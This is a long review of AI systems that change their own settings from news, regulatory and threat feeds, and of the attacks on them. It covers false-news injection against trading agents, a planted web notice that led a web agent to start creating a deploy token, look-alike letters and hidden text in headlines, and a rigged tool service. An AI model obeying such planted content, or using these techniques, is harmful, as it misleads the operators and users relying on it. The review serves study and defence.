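# Attacks on and failures of AI systems that update themselves from news and other outside feeds

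## How a deployed AI system changes its own settings from outside information

Most AI systems run on settings that their developers chose before release. Some newer systems later change part of those settings, with little or no human help, when information arrives from outside the organisation that runs them. For example, a security filter may start checking for a new kind of attack described in a research paper, or a bank's compliance software may update its rules when a regulation changes. Operators want this because updating a system by hand can take weeks. Staff have to notice an event, work out what it means for the system, make the change and test it. But with automatic updates, anyone who can influence the incoming information may be able to change the system, and a wrong or late update can do harm even without an attacker.

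A feed is a stream of outside information that a system reads automatically, such as news, social posts, regulatory notices or threat reports. A setting is anything that determines how a deployed system behaves: its instructions, rules and thresholds, its stored memory, the tools it may use, or its model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Some settings lapse quickly, but a standing rule is a setting that stays in force after the information that caused it is gone. An update loop is the automatic path from a feed item to a changed setting.

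### Acting on news and changing because of news

A trading program changes its own settings if it reads a bad headline about a company and halves the maximum amount of that company's stock it may hold. The new limit affects every later decision, including those made long after the publisher has withdrawn the story. If the program had only sold the stock, its rules would have stayed the same, and a false headline would have caused just one bad trade.

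An agent's memory can act like a setting. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys trading agents, which are programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) that place orders themselves. It describes a hypothetical case in which an altered headline about an upgrade of Nvidia's stock reaches an agent's news feed on day 1, and the agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 triggers a review. Nobody changed the agent's rules, but the stored belief shaped orders two and four days after the headline arrived, as a standing rule would have. Ren and colleagues consider it an open problem how a reviewer could find every later decision that one corrupted input affected.

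Researchers have run far more experiments on systems that act on news than on systems that rewrite themselves, and findings about the first kind apply only partly to the second. An experiment on a trading agent can show that a language model accepts a false story as true, but not whether a rule based on that story would pass testing and be deployed.

### From a feed item to a changed setting

An update loop has seven steps. The system collects items, extracts a claim from each, judges whether the claim is relevant, translates it into a proposed setting, tests the proposal, deploys it, and reverses it if it turns out badly. Real designs merge or skip some steps, and a person can check the system's work at almost any of them.

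Even collecting information requires judgement, because no operator can read everything. *ComplianceNLP* (2026), a paper on a tool for tracking financial regulation, reports that financial institutions must follow more than 60,000 regulatory events a year, or about 165 a day. Automatic collectors use proxies for quality. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Every week or month, the filter searches for public collections of jailbreaks and chooses among them by signs of popularity. These signs are a reasonable guide to quality as long as nobody has a motive to inflate them.

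How well software extracts rules from a document depends a good deal on where it splits the text. The pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) turns policy documents into machine-readable rules. When it split documents into overlapping passages, its language model produced the same rule several times. Splitting them into single sentences avoided the duplicates but produced vague rules whenever a clause depended on a qualifier in a neighbouring sentence. The pipeline also discards passages with no obvious sign of an obligation before the language model reads them, which saves money but may lose some obligations.

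The fullest public account of how a system judges relevance comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor updates its guardrail, a small separate model that screens users' messages to a larger model and the larger model's answers. The software converts each live conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from that vector to the ten nearest examples in the guardrail's training data. Conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own distances count as novel. The software groups these conversations, and once a group has at least 30 members, Sangfor's security staff decide whether it represents a new harm, harmless drift or noise. An outsider could easily produce 30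 similar conversations, so protection against manipulation depends mostly on the staff's judgment.

Translation turns the claim into something the system can use, such as an extra sentence in a prompt, a number, a block of code or a set of training examples. Sangfor's loop generates about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, and retrains the guardrail on a selection of them. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, argues that lending systems should keep their weights fixed and change only instructions, tool logic and the arrangement of components, because a reviewer can read an edit to a text. This is the step where a true report can become a wrong rule, whatever form the output takes. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a method for converting regulations into program code, starts from the observation that translating legal provisions into formal rules still frequently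 produces inconsistencies and logical mistakes.

Sangfor tests the retrained guardrail model using the F1 score, a measure out of 100 that falls when the guardrail misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. The model can ship if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the loop generates new data. In all other cases, the model gets another round of training. These tests measure whether the model has learned from the examples, but not whether the threat in them was real.

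A cautious operator then runs the new version where it can do little harm. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their intended job. In shadow mode, the filter checks live traffic but blocks nothing, so engineers can compare its judgements with what legitimate customers asked for before any customer is affected.

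A change is easiest to reverse when the system is designed to allow it. Sangfor trains each version from the original base model instead of the previous version, so the company can discard a bad round of training and later versions are unaffected. Reversing a change restores the old setting, but it does not bring back customers the bad rule turned away, and someone must first notice that the rule is bad.

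### Sentiment scores that move a limit

Deployed AI systems update their settings from outside information in three ways. They adjust a numeric limit based on sentiment scores, rewrite rules based on regulation trackers, or create new safeguards based on threat or incident reports.

*Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) describes a typical design. Up to three methods score each headline: a lexical method, a statistical method, and a language model that rates it from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The engine averages the scores, weighting each by a fixed number (0.20 for lexical, 0.45 for statistical, 0.35 for the language model) times the method's confidence in its score. Only the statistical method adapts to changing market conditions by itself. The language model is off by default because of its cost, so the statistical method has about 69 per cent of the total weight when it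 and the lexical method are equally confident.

A rule then ties the score to a limit. In *Regret-Driven Portfolios* (2026), a portfolio rule responds to the level of an index of investor fear and greed. The version that worked best suspended rebalancing whenever the index had moved by more than 20 points in five days. Both studies are about trading, so they count as evidence about systems that act on news. The same arithmetic applies to a system that changes its own settings, and an invented case shows how an attacker could use it.

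Let s be a running alarm score between 0 and 1, and let x be the score of the newest item. After each item the system replaces s with

(1 − a)s + ax

where a, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest item counts. The system enters a strict mode, in which it refuses more requests, when s exceeds 0.55. Start from s = 0.2 and send one false item with x = 1. If a = 0.5, the new score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and strict mode starts at once. If a = 0.1, the new score is only 0.28. Further false items take it to 0.352, 0.417, 0.475 and 0.528, and the sixth takes it to 0.575, over the line. In general, n such items in a row bring the score to 1 − 0.8(1 − a)ⁿ, so a single item is enough whenever a is greater than 0.4375.

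The slower setting delays the response to real news by the same amount. If a real emergency produces one report an hour, the system with a = 0.5 reacts to the first report, and the system with a = 0.1 reacts five hours later. No value of a avoids this, because the formula treats true and false items the same.

The attacker needs six false items in the best case, and nine if a calm item with x = 0.2 follows each false one. One false report can easily supply all six, since many outlets reprint the same story. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) deals with repetition by grouping articles about the same event and scoring only the most central article in each group. With that change, six copies of a false story would raise s only from 0.2 to 0.28. But reports from six newsrooms that had each confirmed a real emergency would also count as one item, so strict mode would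 not start then either.

Whether strict mode amounts to a standing rule depends on how it ends. If it ends when s falls back below 0.55, one calm item ends it in both versions, because s drops to 0.4 with a = 0.5 and to 0.537 with a = 0.1. If it stays on until an engineer switches it off, the false story continues to affect the system until then.

### Regulations and threat reports that become rules

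Regulation trackers work with text throughout. *ComplianceNLP* extracts obligations from new rules, compares them with a firm's internal policies and reports the gaps for the firm to close. Its F1 score is 87.7 on its own benchmark. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) presents a prototype from Erste Bank that extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks loan applications against them. On 11 real applications with known exceptions to policy, the prototype found most of the exceptions, along with other problems that human reviewers had missed. It also raised false alarms, and Voboril concludes that it cannot fully replace human judgement. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (2026) describes language-model compliance tools in general as mostly advisory, extracting, explaining or recommending obligations without any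 connection to the process that puts workflows into service.

Security teams face the same translation problem with threat reports, which are written in prose and have to be turned into rules that a machine can match against its logs. The system in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) converts these reports into Sigma rules, a common format for describing suspicious activity. *CTI-REALM* (2026) lists several similar tools. One of them, LLMCloudHunter, extracts the software calls that an attack uses, and 92 per cent of the calls it extracts are correct. According to *CTI-REALM*, the tools focus on writing or grading individual rules and do not cover the whole process from report to working detection. Chang and colleagues' prototype does cover the whole process, but for the narrower task of filtering prompts. It adds summaries of newly published attacks directly to the knowledge base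 that the filter consults.

*HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for web agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites. The system draws on both policy documents and incidents. Its Policy Agent extracts text from external documents, uses a language model to resolve ambiguities and standardise the wording, and merges duplicates. It stores each policy as a record with a description, definitions, a scope, a risk level and examples of violations. Its Utility Agent reads the web agent's reasoning two consecutive steps at a time and checks whether the web agent is breaking a policy or drifting from its task. If so, the Utility Agent writes guidance and the web agent reconsiders.

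The Policy Agent also adds each new violation to a list in the database, unless it is more than 85 per cent similar to a case already on file. The list holds 5, 7 or 10 cases, depending on whether the risk is low, medium or high, and when it is full, each new case replaces the oldest. The examples HarmonyGuard uses to interpret its policies are therefore the part that keeps changing during use. A mistaken case stays on the list until enough new violations push it out.

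Chen and colleagues compared the full system with a version that extracts policies but never updates them. On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of 235 tasks with safety policies, updating raised compliance with consent policies from 91.6 to 92.5 per cent and with execution policies from 89.8 to 91.5 per cent. Compliance with boundary policies stayed at 99.4 per cent. The largest gain came on WASP, a set of 84 tasks in which web pages contain malicious text, where compliance under malicious-link attacks on GitHub rose from 66.7 to 90.5 per cent. With four types of attack in the set, that is roughly five more tasks out of 21. But over three rounds of adaptation, compliance under plain-text attacks on GitHub fell from 100 to 90.5 per cent, while the share of those tasks that the agent finished within policy rose from 71.4 to 90.5 per cent.

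Those gains from updating are modest, and they depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the external documents are trustworthy, which matters more here than the size of the gains. They tested malicious web pages against a system with honest policies, so their results don't show what would happen if somebody planted a false policy document.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose a five-layer system for governing AI tools across a company. Four layers would find the tools in use, score their risks, enforce policy on each interaction and keep an audit log. The fifth, an adaptive policy layer, would measure which policies cause too many false alarms or are routinely bypassed, search the logs for attack patterns that no policy covers, and keep a database of laws in several jurisdictions so that it could flag a gap when a law changed. This layer would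 only recommend changes, and authorised people would set the policies, thresholds and exceptions.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi justify their proposal by the speed of attacks, citing an intrusion in which the attacker moved between machines in 27 seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and respond. That is a good reason to enforce existing rules automatically, and their enforcement layer aims to decide within a tenth of a second. Attack speed is a much weaker reason to rewrite the rules that quickly, which may be why the adaptive layer only makes recommendations. They have built no prototype and have no performance data, and they checked the proposal against three past incidents only on paper.

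### False evidence, false instructions and honest mistakes

One kind of attack that can enter through a feed is prompt injection, which plants text that a system wrongly obeys as an instruction. In a typical case from Chen and colleagues, the user wanted the web agent to comment on a GitHub issue that work was under way. A notice on the page, headed "ATTENTION", said that the agent must first create a deploy token (an access credential) and include it in a web address. The agent accepted this as part of its task and set out to create the token, but the Utility Agent intervened.

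Information injection plants false content that a system treats as evidence, without giving the system any instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this attack on trading agents in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. They explain the difference through what they call the agent's input contract, which is to "treat news as evidence and act on it." A fabricated report that a chief executive is under arrest satisfies that contract just as a real one would, so the agent breaks none of its own rules by responding. Wang and Saxena conclude that a defender cannot distinguish the fake from genuine breaking news of the same form by examining the content alone. The defender needs to know where the item came from or consider the agent's own market position.

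The two attacks are more alike in an update loop than in trading. A regulation is full of commands, and a regulation tracker turns those commands into rules, so a filter that removed everything resembling an instruction would remove the regulation too. The loop can instead try to separate commands to the regulated firm from commands to the software reading the text. A forged notice in proper legal style passes that test because every command in it is addressed to the firm.

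Many harmful updates involve no attacker. A model may misread a true report. A person may encode a new regulation wrongly, and the system will then optimise towards the mistake, as Akhtyamov points out. The right rule may also come too late. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to close each new gap by hand, and the automated loop still leaves customers exposed for 16 to 24 hours. The remedy depends on the cause. Proof of origin would stop a forged notice but wouldn't keep the model from misunderstanding a genuine one. Removing checks shortens the delay but lets more forgeries and misreadings through, which is the same trade-off as raising the value of a in the alarm score.

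### How much of this is in use

Companies already sell systems that act on news. Wang and Saxena note, for example, that Robinhood lets customers connect outside AI agents that trade on their accounts. There is much less public information about systems that change their own settings. The two clearest production cases are at Sangfor and Uber.

Sangfor has updated its guardrail mainly through this loop since April 2026. Over the next two months, 15 new kinds of threat required an update. The loop resolved 14 of them, and the remaining one, an attack in a language with little available text, went to the staff after two failed attempts. The staff gather new attack techniques from customer feedback, recent research papers and security forums, as well as from their own exercises. They spend about two hours on each threat, confirming it and preparing the evidence, and the software does the rest.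 Ming and colleagues could have automated the confirmation, but they kept it manual because they say this keeps the evidence clean and makes the loop hard to poison. They also mention a release review before new versions ship, though they do not count it among the human steps.

Uber refines its lists of permitted and forbidden requests using production traffic and knowledge of new attacks. Engineers test a proposed change offline, review it and run it in shadow mode before releasing it. The outside influence comes mostly from the company's own users, so this is a looser example of a feed.

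Designs differ greatly in what a person approves. At Sangfor, a person approves the evidence, and the thousands of training examples that follow get only automatic checks. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a framework for monitoring whether language models comply with regulation. A person approves a model before it enters production, and from then on the framework can exclude it from service for scoring below a minimum, without a human decision each time. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Santander banking group's AI laboratory, proposes the strictest design. It would accept a policy change only with supporting evidence, the owner's approval, tests showing that earlier behaviour still holds and a plan for reversal. The three researchers add that their architecture is a research proposal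 and does not indicate that Santander runs such systems.

| Design | What changes | Where a person decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues (Sangfor) | Model weights | Confirms each new threat | In production since April 2026 |
| Pal and colleagues (Uber) | Lists of allowed and blocked requests | Reviews each change | In production |
| Chang and colleagues | Knowledge bases of attacks | Nowhere | Research prototype |
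| Chen and colleagues | Policy database | No approval step | Research prototype |
| Akhtyamov | Instructions, tool logic, components | Writes the new rule | Simulation |
| de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | Policies | Approves each change | Proposal |
| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Nothing directly; it recommends | Sets every policy | Proposal |

No publicly documented production system changes its rules, thresholds or weights from an outside feed without human approval. The designs that do are prototypes. This is weak evidence that no such production systems exist, because companies have little reason to publish details of their defences, and a threshold that follows a news score is probably too simple to merit a paper. The most likely exception is stored memory. Ren and colleagues describe trading agents whose beliefs persist across sessions and influence later orders, and some agents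 already trade with real money. Such systems are probably changing their memory without approval now, although the survey does not document a particular case.

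## False news that changes an AI agent's decision

Most of the evidence on false news comes from trading agents because they are easy to experiment on. A researcher can replay a day of historical prices and news, add one false item and see whether the agent places a different order. The experiments end with the order, so they don't test whether the false item would go on to change any of the agent's settings.

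Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which planted text changed the system's behaviour. Each study defines a change differently, so a rate of 27 per cent in one and 62 per cent in another does not mean that the second attack was twice as effective.

### Why a false report can succeed where a command fails

Wang and Saxena made the fullest comparison of false reports with planted commands, covering about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. Their main agent is a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, the agent receives prices, technical indicators, its current holding and a block of news, and replies with an order to buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena recorded its decision without any planted text, then added one planted item and counted the attack as a success if the action or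 the number of shares changed. To check whether decisions changed by chance, they ran the agent 150 more times with nothing planted, and no decision changed.

False information changed 62 per cent of decisions, compared with 14 per cent for planted commands. The most successful kind of command, which claimed authority over the agent, changed 23 per cent. The least successful kind of false information, a vague statement that sentiment about a stock had turned, changed 51 per cent. A single concrete claim presented as breaking news changed 79 per cent.

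Unlike a false report, a command to drop the trading policy conflicts with the agent's instructions. Wang and Saxena point out that similar commands have succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against general-purpose models, which had no such policy to follow.

The comparison is slightly unfair in both directions. One of the four kinds of command tried to misuse tools, which this agent does not have. Without that kind, commands reach 16 per cent. One of the five kinds of false information was partly a command, because it also told the agent to decide on a few chosen indicators alone, and without it false information reaches 64 per cent. A larger uncertainty is that Wang and Saxena wrote all the planted text in advance and did not refine it. An attacker who kept improving a command might do much better than 14 per cent.

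Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that false content is itself a security problem. Defences against prompt injection look for hidden commands, so they miss attacks that contain only false or misleading information. Schlichtkrull therefore proposes that agents check claims against other evidence and weigh how trustworthy a source is, which would make automated fact-checking part of a system's security.

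### The cues that made a false claim convincing

Wang and Saxena took five false items and varied their wording one feature at a time. One of them, a report that a chief executive was under arrest, had changed the decision in every run. It never did so when they removed either the source it named or the words that made it sound urgent, even though the claim was the same. Adding an admission of doubt cut success by 60 to 80 per cent, while length made little difference.

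The study's most striking result, the fall from 100 per cent to zero, rests on very little data. Wang and Saxena tried each item on a single stock, five times per wording, and the agent answers so consistently that five runs give little more information than one. The result shows that credibility cues can decide whether a false claim works, but it is unknown how often they do. When other researchers planted articles for language models that forecast events, however, the publisher named in the article made no difference. Wang and Saxena suggest that attribution carries weight in a trading policy but not in a forecast.

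Even if named sources and an urgent tone matter this much, an operator can't simply remove them. Real breaking news has them too, so an agent that never saw them would presumably miss real events.

The kind of event also affected how often decisions changed. In a further 990 runs with 22 kinds of invented event, regulatory and legal news changed 67 per cent of decisions, news about executives, insiders and short sellers changed 64 per cent, and vague talk of momentum or doom changed only 26 per cent. Rates varied widely within these categories. Among regulatory items, a rumour about export controls changed 87 per cent of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the US securities regulator changed only 29 per cent. When a false item changed a decision, the new action matched the one the item was meant to cause in 87 per cent of cases, but in only 52 per cent when the item was vague.

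The first of those figures is concerning for compliance systems, which also read regulatory news to update their rules, but it is weak evidence about them. A trading agent that buys on a rumour of export controls has one line of news to go on, while a regulation tracker works from the text of a rule and can look for the original.

Wang and Saxena placed a false item among as many as 240 other headlines, and it still changed the decision in every run. They had made up the other headlines for the test. These were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. Genuine reports that the executive was at work that morning might have helped, but Wang and Saxena have not tested this.

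### What the agent was about to do anyway

A false item can change an agent's decision only if it supports a different one. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a fake panel of technical indicators changed 91 per cent of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, and 12 per cent when it had been about to buy. They attribute the difference to the real indicators, which already supported buying and which the fake panel could not override. A simpler explanation may be that the fake panel they describe was favourable, so it gave an agent that was about to buy no reason to change its decision.

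A concrete false claim changed 69 per cent of the decisions to hold and all of the decisions to buy. The measure showed no effect when the agent already owned the stock, because the agent had decided to sell before any false news was planted, so a false report that made it sell counted as a failed attack. Wang and Saxena therefore don't treat this result as a sign of robustness.

The choice of stock affected the attacks' success rate more than the kind of false information did. The rate ranged from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon. The agent's plans explain some of this variation, since the rate averaged 68 per cent for the ten stocks it planned to hold and 48 per cent for the five it planned to buy. They don't explain all of it, because Microsoft had the lowest rate but was among the ten. One trading day is too little data to tell whether the rest came from the company's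 sector, its size or how much text about it the model had processed.

The effect of false news also depended on settings that the operator had chosen for other reasons. In a test with five stocks, false news changed 70 per cent of decisions when the agent's trading mode was aggressive, 55 per cent when it was medium and 28 per cent when it was conservative. Conservative mode protected the agent only on the three stocks where it planned no trade, for which the rate fell to zero. The rate stayed at 70 per cent on the two stocks the agent planned to buy.

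The effect of false news on a system that updates itself should also depend on the system's current state. A false alarm cannot tighten a filter that is already at its strictest, and an attack that works today may fail after the next legitimate update. A test of one system in one state would not show these differences.

The agent's one reliable defence was that it evidently checked which company a claim was about, though not whether the claim was true. When Wang and Saxena showed it a false item about one company while it was deciding about another, the item changed only 7 per cent of decisions. Nearly all of those changes involved related companies. False news about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed about a third of decisions on Nvidia, and false news about Amazon changed 29 per cent of decisions on Google.

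### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest false items on two better models, GPT-4o (the larger version of GPT-4o-mini) and GPT-5 (a reasoning model from 2025). The table shows the share of decisions that changed across five stocks. The average counts concrete claims twice because two of the five items were concrete claims.

| Model | Concrete false claim | Vague sentiment | Fake indicators | Fake agreement between sources | Average |
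|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o completely rejected the fake indicators and the fake agreement. Wang and Saxena reason that a larger model detects when planted text contradicts the real data it has, whereas a report of an arrest contradicts none of that data. This explanation fits GPT-4o well but GPT-5 badly, because the fake indicators changed 60 per cent of GPT-5's decisions, three times the rate for the smallest model. The test used only one false item of this kind, on five stocks with three runs each, so the GPT-5 result may not mean much, and the same is true of the explanation for GPT-4o.

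GPT-5 resisted concrete false claims better than the other two, but not consistently. The claims changed between 33 and 100 per cent of its decisions on three stocks it owned, and none of its decisions on two stocks it did not own.

These tests also made the attack harder than it would be in practice, because a marker labelled the planted text as adversarial. In a separate test on three stocks, Wang and Saxena removed the marker and put the false item at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline. It changed 60 per cent of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 70 per cent by GPT-4.1-mini, 72 per cent by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 46 per cent by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The figure for Claude had been zero with the marker.

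The item's position changed along with its label, so the test can't show which of the two mattered. The 46 to 72 per cent range is also somewhat too high as an estimate for false news in general, because the 12 items tested were those that had worked best on the main agent.

More recent models still have this problem. In a companion study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position in a single stock. All three sold their entire position after one fake headline, and did so again after seeing the fake press release behind a real crash in 2000. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that traders would rarely use those models on breaking news, because they cost more and the price would move before they answered. That argument is weaker for a system that updates its rules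 once a day, because it has time to wait for a better model.

### Several agents instead of one

Developers often split a trading decision among several agents, and Wang and Saxena tested whether this protects against false information. They compared three arrangements on eight stocks, using a test in which false information changed 75 per cent of a single agent's decisions. In a chain, where a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to a trader, false information changed 28 per cent of the trader's decisions. It changed 9 per cent when an aggregator combined reports from three analysts with different specialities before the trader saw them. When three analysts instead debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole debate, it changed 74 per cent, about the same as for a single agent.

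All these agents were language models, and none of the arrangements removed the false story, which appeared in the output of at least one agent along the way in every run. With an aggregator, the trader received a hedged summary that set the story beside other evidence, and it usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like a conclusion they had all reached. Asking more agents for an opinion therefore gives no protection if the same item can persuade them all.

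An arrangement that rarely trades would also score well here, so Wang and Saxena compared each arrangement's decisions with those it made without an attack. The figures became 10 per cent for the aggregator, 31 per cent for the chain and 84 per cent for the debate. This rules out the possibility that the aggregator never trades, but not that it rarely does, because only one of the eight stocks produced a trade without an attack.

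A more serious doubt is that an aggregator that makes the trader ignore a false arrest report should usually make it ignore a true one that reads the same. Wang and Saxena report roughly zero false alarms, but they measured this on ordinary days, with no real shock that the agent should have acted on. The aggregator's three analysts also read the same feed, so they could check a claim against prices and indicators but not against an independent source.

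The chain may be the more informative case for update loops, because a loop also passes an item through several steps before anything changes. The drop in the attack success rate from 75 to 28 per cent suggests that such steps filter out some attacks even when nobody designed them as a defence, but more than a quarter still succeed.

### From a changed decision to a loss

Wang and Saxena count every changed decision as a successful attack, even one that saves the agent from a bad purchase. To measure the financial effect, they replayed two months of prices for six stocks with an agent that had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. One false item barely affected the result. Daily false items that pushed the agent to buy made it $1,309 richer on average, mostly because Micron's stock happened to rise, but also exposed it to deeper losses along the way. Daily false items that pushed it to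 sell cost it $309 on average.

The attacker controlled what the agent did, but whether those actions made money depended on the market. Because historical prices do not respond to the agent's orders, the replay could not show how its trades would affect prices. If many agents sold at once on the same false story, the price would fall and the losses would be much larger.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested subtler false news on an agent that trades Bitcoin. Their software alters a detail in genuine news, such as a figure, a date, a cause or the direction of a trend. It keeps only versions that stay close to the original and evade a detector, and it learns from the agent's reactions which changes work. Over 60 days in March and April 2023, it changed the agent's decision on 16 days (26.67 per cent). Part of the method plants a bias, such as overconfidence, in the agent's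 instructions, which an attacker who can only publish news could not do. Without that part, the software changed 14 decisions.

The agent earned 22.3 per cent under this attack and 23.5 per cent without it. Under three rival attacks, which changed fewer of its decisions, it earned between 40 and 53 per cent. Returns are a poor measure of the harm here, because a few trades in a volatile asset can change them greatly over two months.

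Liu and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. When they gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. The summary gives the agent a reason to hesitate when a story and the market disagree, but it does not establish whether the story is true. It helps against a false report of a trend and should help much less against a false report of an arrest, since the market will not have reacted to that yet.

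The amount of freedom an agent has also affects how much false news harms its results. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed one October of trading in about 100 large US technology and other Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81 per cent without news and 11.59 per cent with genuine news. When they fed it a coordinated set of fake stories, it earned 5.26 per cent, less than it had earned without any news.

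A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83 per cent when given the same fake stories, about the same return as the freer agent but with far less risk. Its largest holding averaged 13 per cent of the portfolio, against 41 per cent for the freer agent, and it kept most of its money in cash. The second agent still responded to the fake stories, but its fixed steps limited how much it could stake on them, so Yan and colleagues do not call this resistance to misinformation.

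The clearest evidence of losses comes from Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. They built a system that combines a price forecast with a sentiment score from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, and had it trade ten large US stocks over 14 months of historical data. With unaltered headlines, it returned 19.22 per cent. They then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, reran the 14 months, and repeated this for every stock on every day with news.

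They altered the headlines in two ways, both invisible to a human reader. Swapping letters in a company's name for look-alikes from another alphabet stopped the system from matching 99 per cent of headlines to the right stock. Adding hidden text with bad news reversed the sentiment of 66 per cent. The letter swap adds no false claim and only hides a true report from the system, yet it did slightly more damage. It lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, compared with 3.18 points for the hidden text.

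Altering one day's headlines can have a large effect because a different trade that day changes the system's holdings and cash, which are the starting point for every later trade. The size of the effect therefore depends a great deal on luck. The worst result came from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, which reduced the return by 17.7 points, nearly the entire profit. Both methods produced exactly this loss, so the cause was probably one missed purchase rather than anything particular to either method. Altering headlines about Nvidia on the following day raised the return by 4.58 points.

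Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models in place of FinBERT. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often recognised the swapped letters, and the attack moved its final return by only half a percentage point on average, against 2 points for GPT-5 and 4.5 for FinBERT. But without an attack, o3 returned 16.8 per cent, less than FinBERT or the other two models built for finance, which were among the most vulnerable. An operator who chose a model by its past profits would have picked a vulnerable one.

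### How planted text reaches a feed

The simplest attack is to publish false news where the system will collect it. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who can only post on sites such as X, Reddit and investor forums, or on an imitation of a press-release service. Many agents collect text from such places automatically, and nobody checks its accuracy first. Wang and Saxena intend their results as a minimum with respect to the source's credibility, because an attacker could instead take over a trusted news account, as happened to the Associated Press in 2013.

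Altering a genuine story takes more access. Rizvani and colleagues consider a dishonest writer or editor at the publisher, an intruder between the publisher and the trading firm, and a compromise of the data vendor, which they think is very unlikely. They surveyed 27 people who work in financial technology, of whom 16 said that vendors prepare the news their models use and 10 said that an in-house team does. Nine of the 27 thought it very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, 15 thought it somewhat realistic, and two thought it unrealistic. The group was small and the researchers recruited it themselves, so the answers suggest only that practitioners don't consider the threat far-fetched.

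Ordinary software can copy an altered page without removing the alterations. Rizvani and colleagues tested four popular tools for collecting web pages. Only newspaper3k removed hidden text, and none converted look-alike letters to normal ones by default. These tools are designed to copy pages, not check them, so the mistake lies with whoever passes the copy straight to a language model. Rizvani and colleagues also wrote a filter that always reverses the letter swaps they used, but there are other look-alikes, and a filter that replaces too many characters damages legitimate headlines.

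An agent can also fetch false data through a tool. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Yan and colleagues replaced the service that supplied prices and news with one that behaved normally until a set date, then returned invented figures and matching stories. The agent bought heavily during an invented crash, then sold everything during an invented recovery. This attack is much stronger than a false post because the same attacker supplies both the news and the prices, so the agent can't check one against the other, a step that helped Liu and colleagues' agent.

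A planted item in the collection must also be retrieved, because most agents read only the items that a search step selects. In the Bitcoin tests, 69 per cent of the items the agent retrieved were planted. (Ren and colleagues describe this figure as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, which is a different quantity.) A rival method had a higher retrieval figure, 73 per cent, but changed only 15 per cent of decisions. Liu and colleagues conclude that an item has to be relevant to the decision as well as retrieved. Both retrieval figures come from tests in which the attacker added new items every day, and an agent with a large and varied supply of news would presumably retrieve far fewer planted items.

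Few designs would stop a false item that had reached this point. In their companion study, Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both verifies an item's source and checks the item against other sources before acting.

### Steering an agent by choosing what it reads

Someone who controls which posts an agent reads may not need to plant any. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) studied agents that read a series of posts about remote work and then recommended a mainly in-office, hybrid or mainly remote policy for a company. The posts contained no commands, and the final question was always the same.

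The first version of the study, from June 2026, covered 2,785 decisions and reported large effects from one-sided feeds. Reviewers pointed out that the one-sided posts came from a separate set that a model had written to be persuasive, so they differed from the ordinary posts in tone and relevance as well as in the side they took. In October, Usman published new experiments that drew every feed from a single pool of 100 posts, with the two sides balanced for how strong the opinions were and how heated the language was.

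The effect of post selection persisted in one of two models. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, recommended mainly remote work in all 50 trials when the selection was balanced or favoured remote work. When 40 of the 50 posts favoured the office and the rest were neutral, it switched to hybrid work in 34 trials. Google's Gemma 4 recommended hybrid work in every trial. Showing Llama the same 50 posts in a different order had no significant effect, so the switch was due to which posts it saw rather than which came last.

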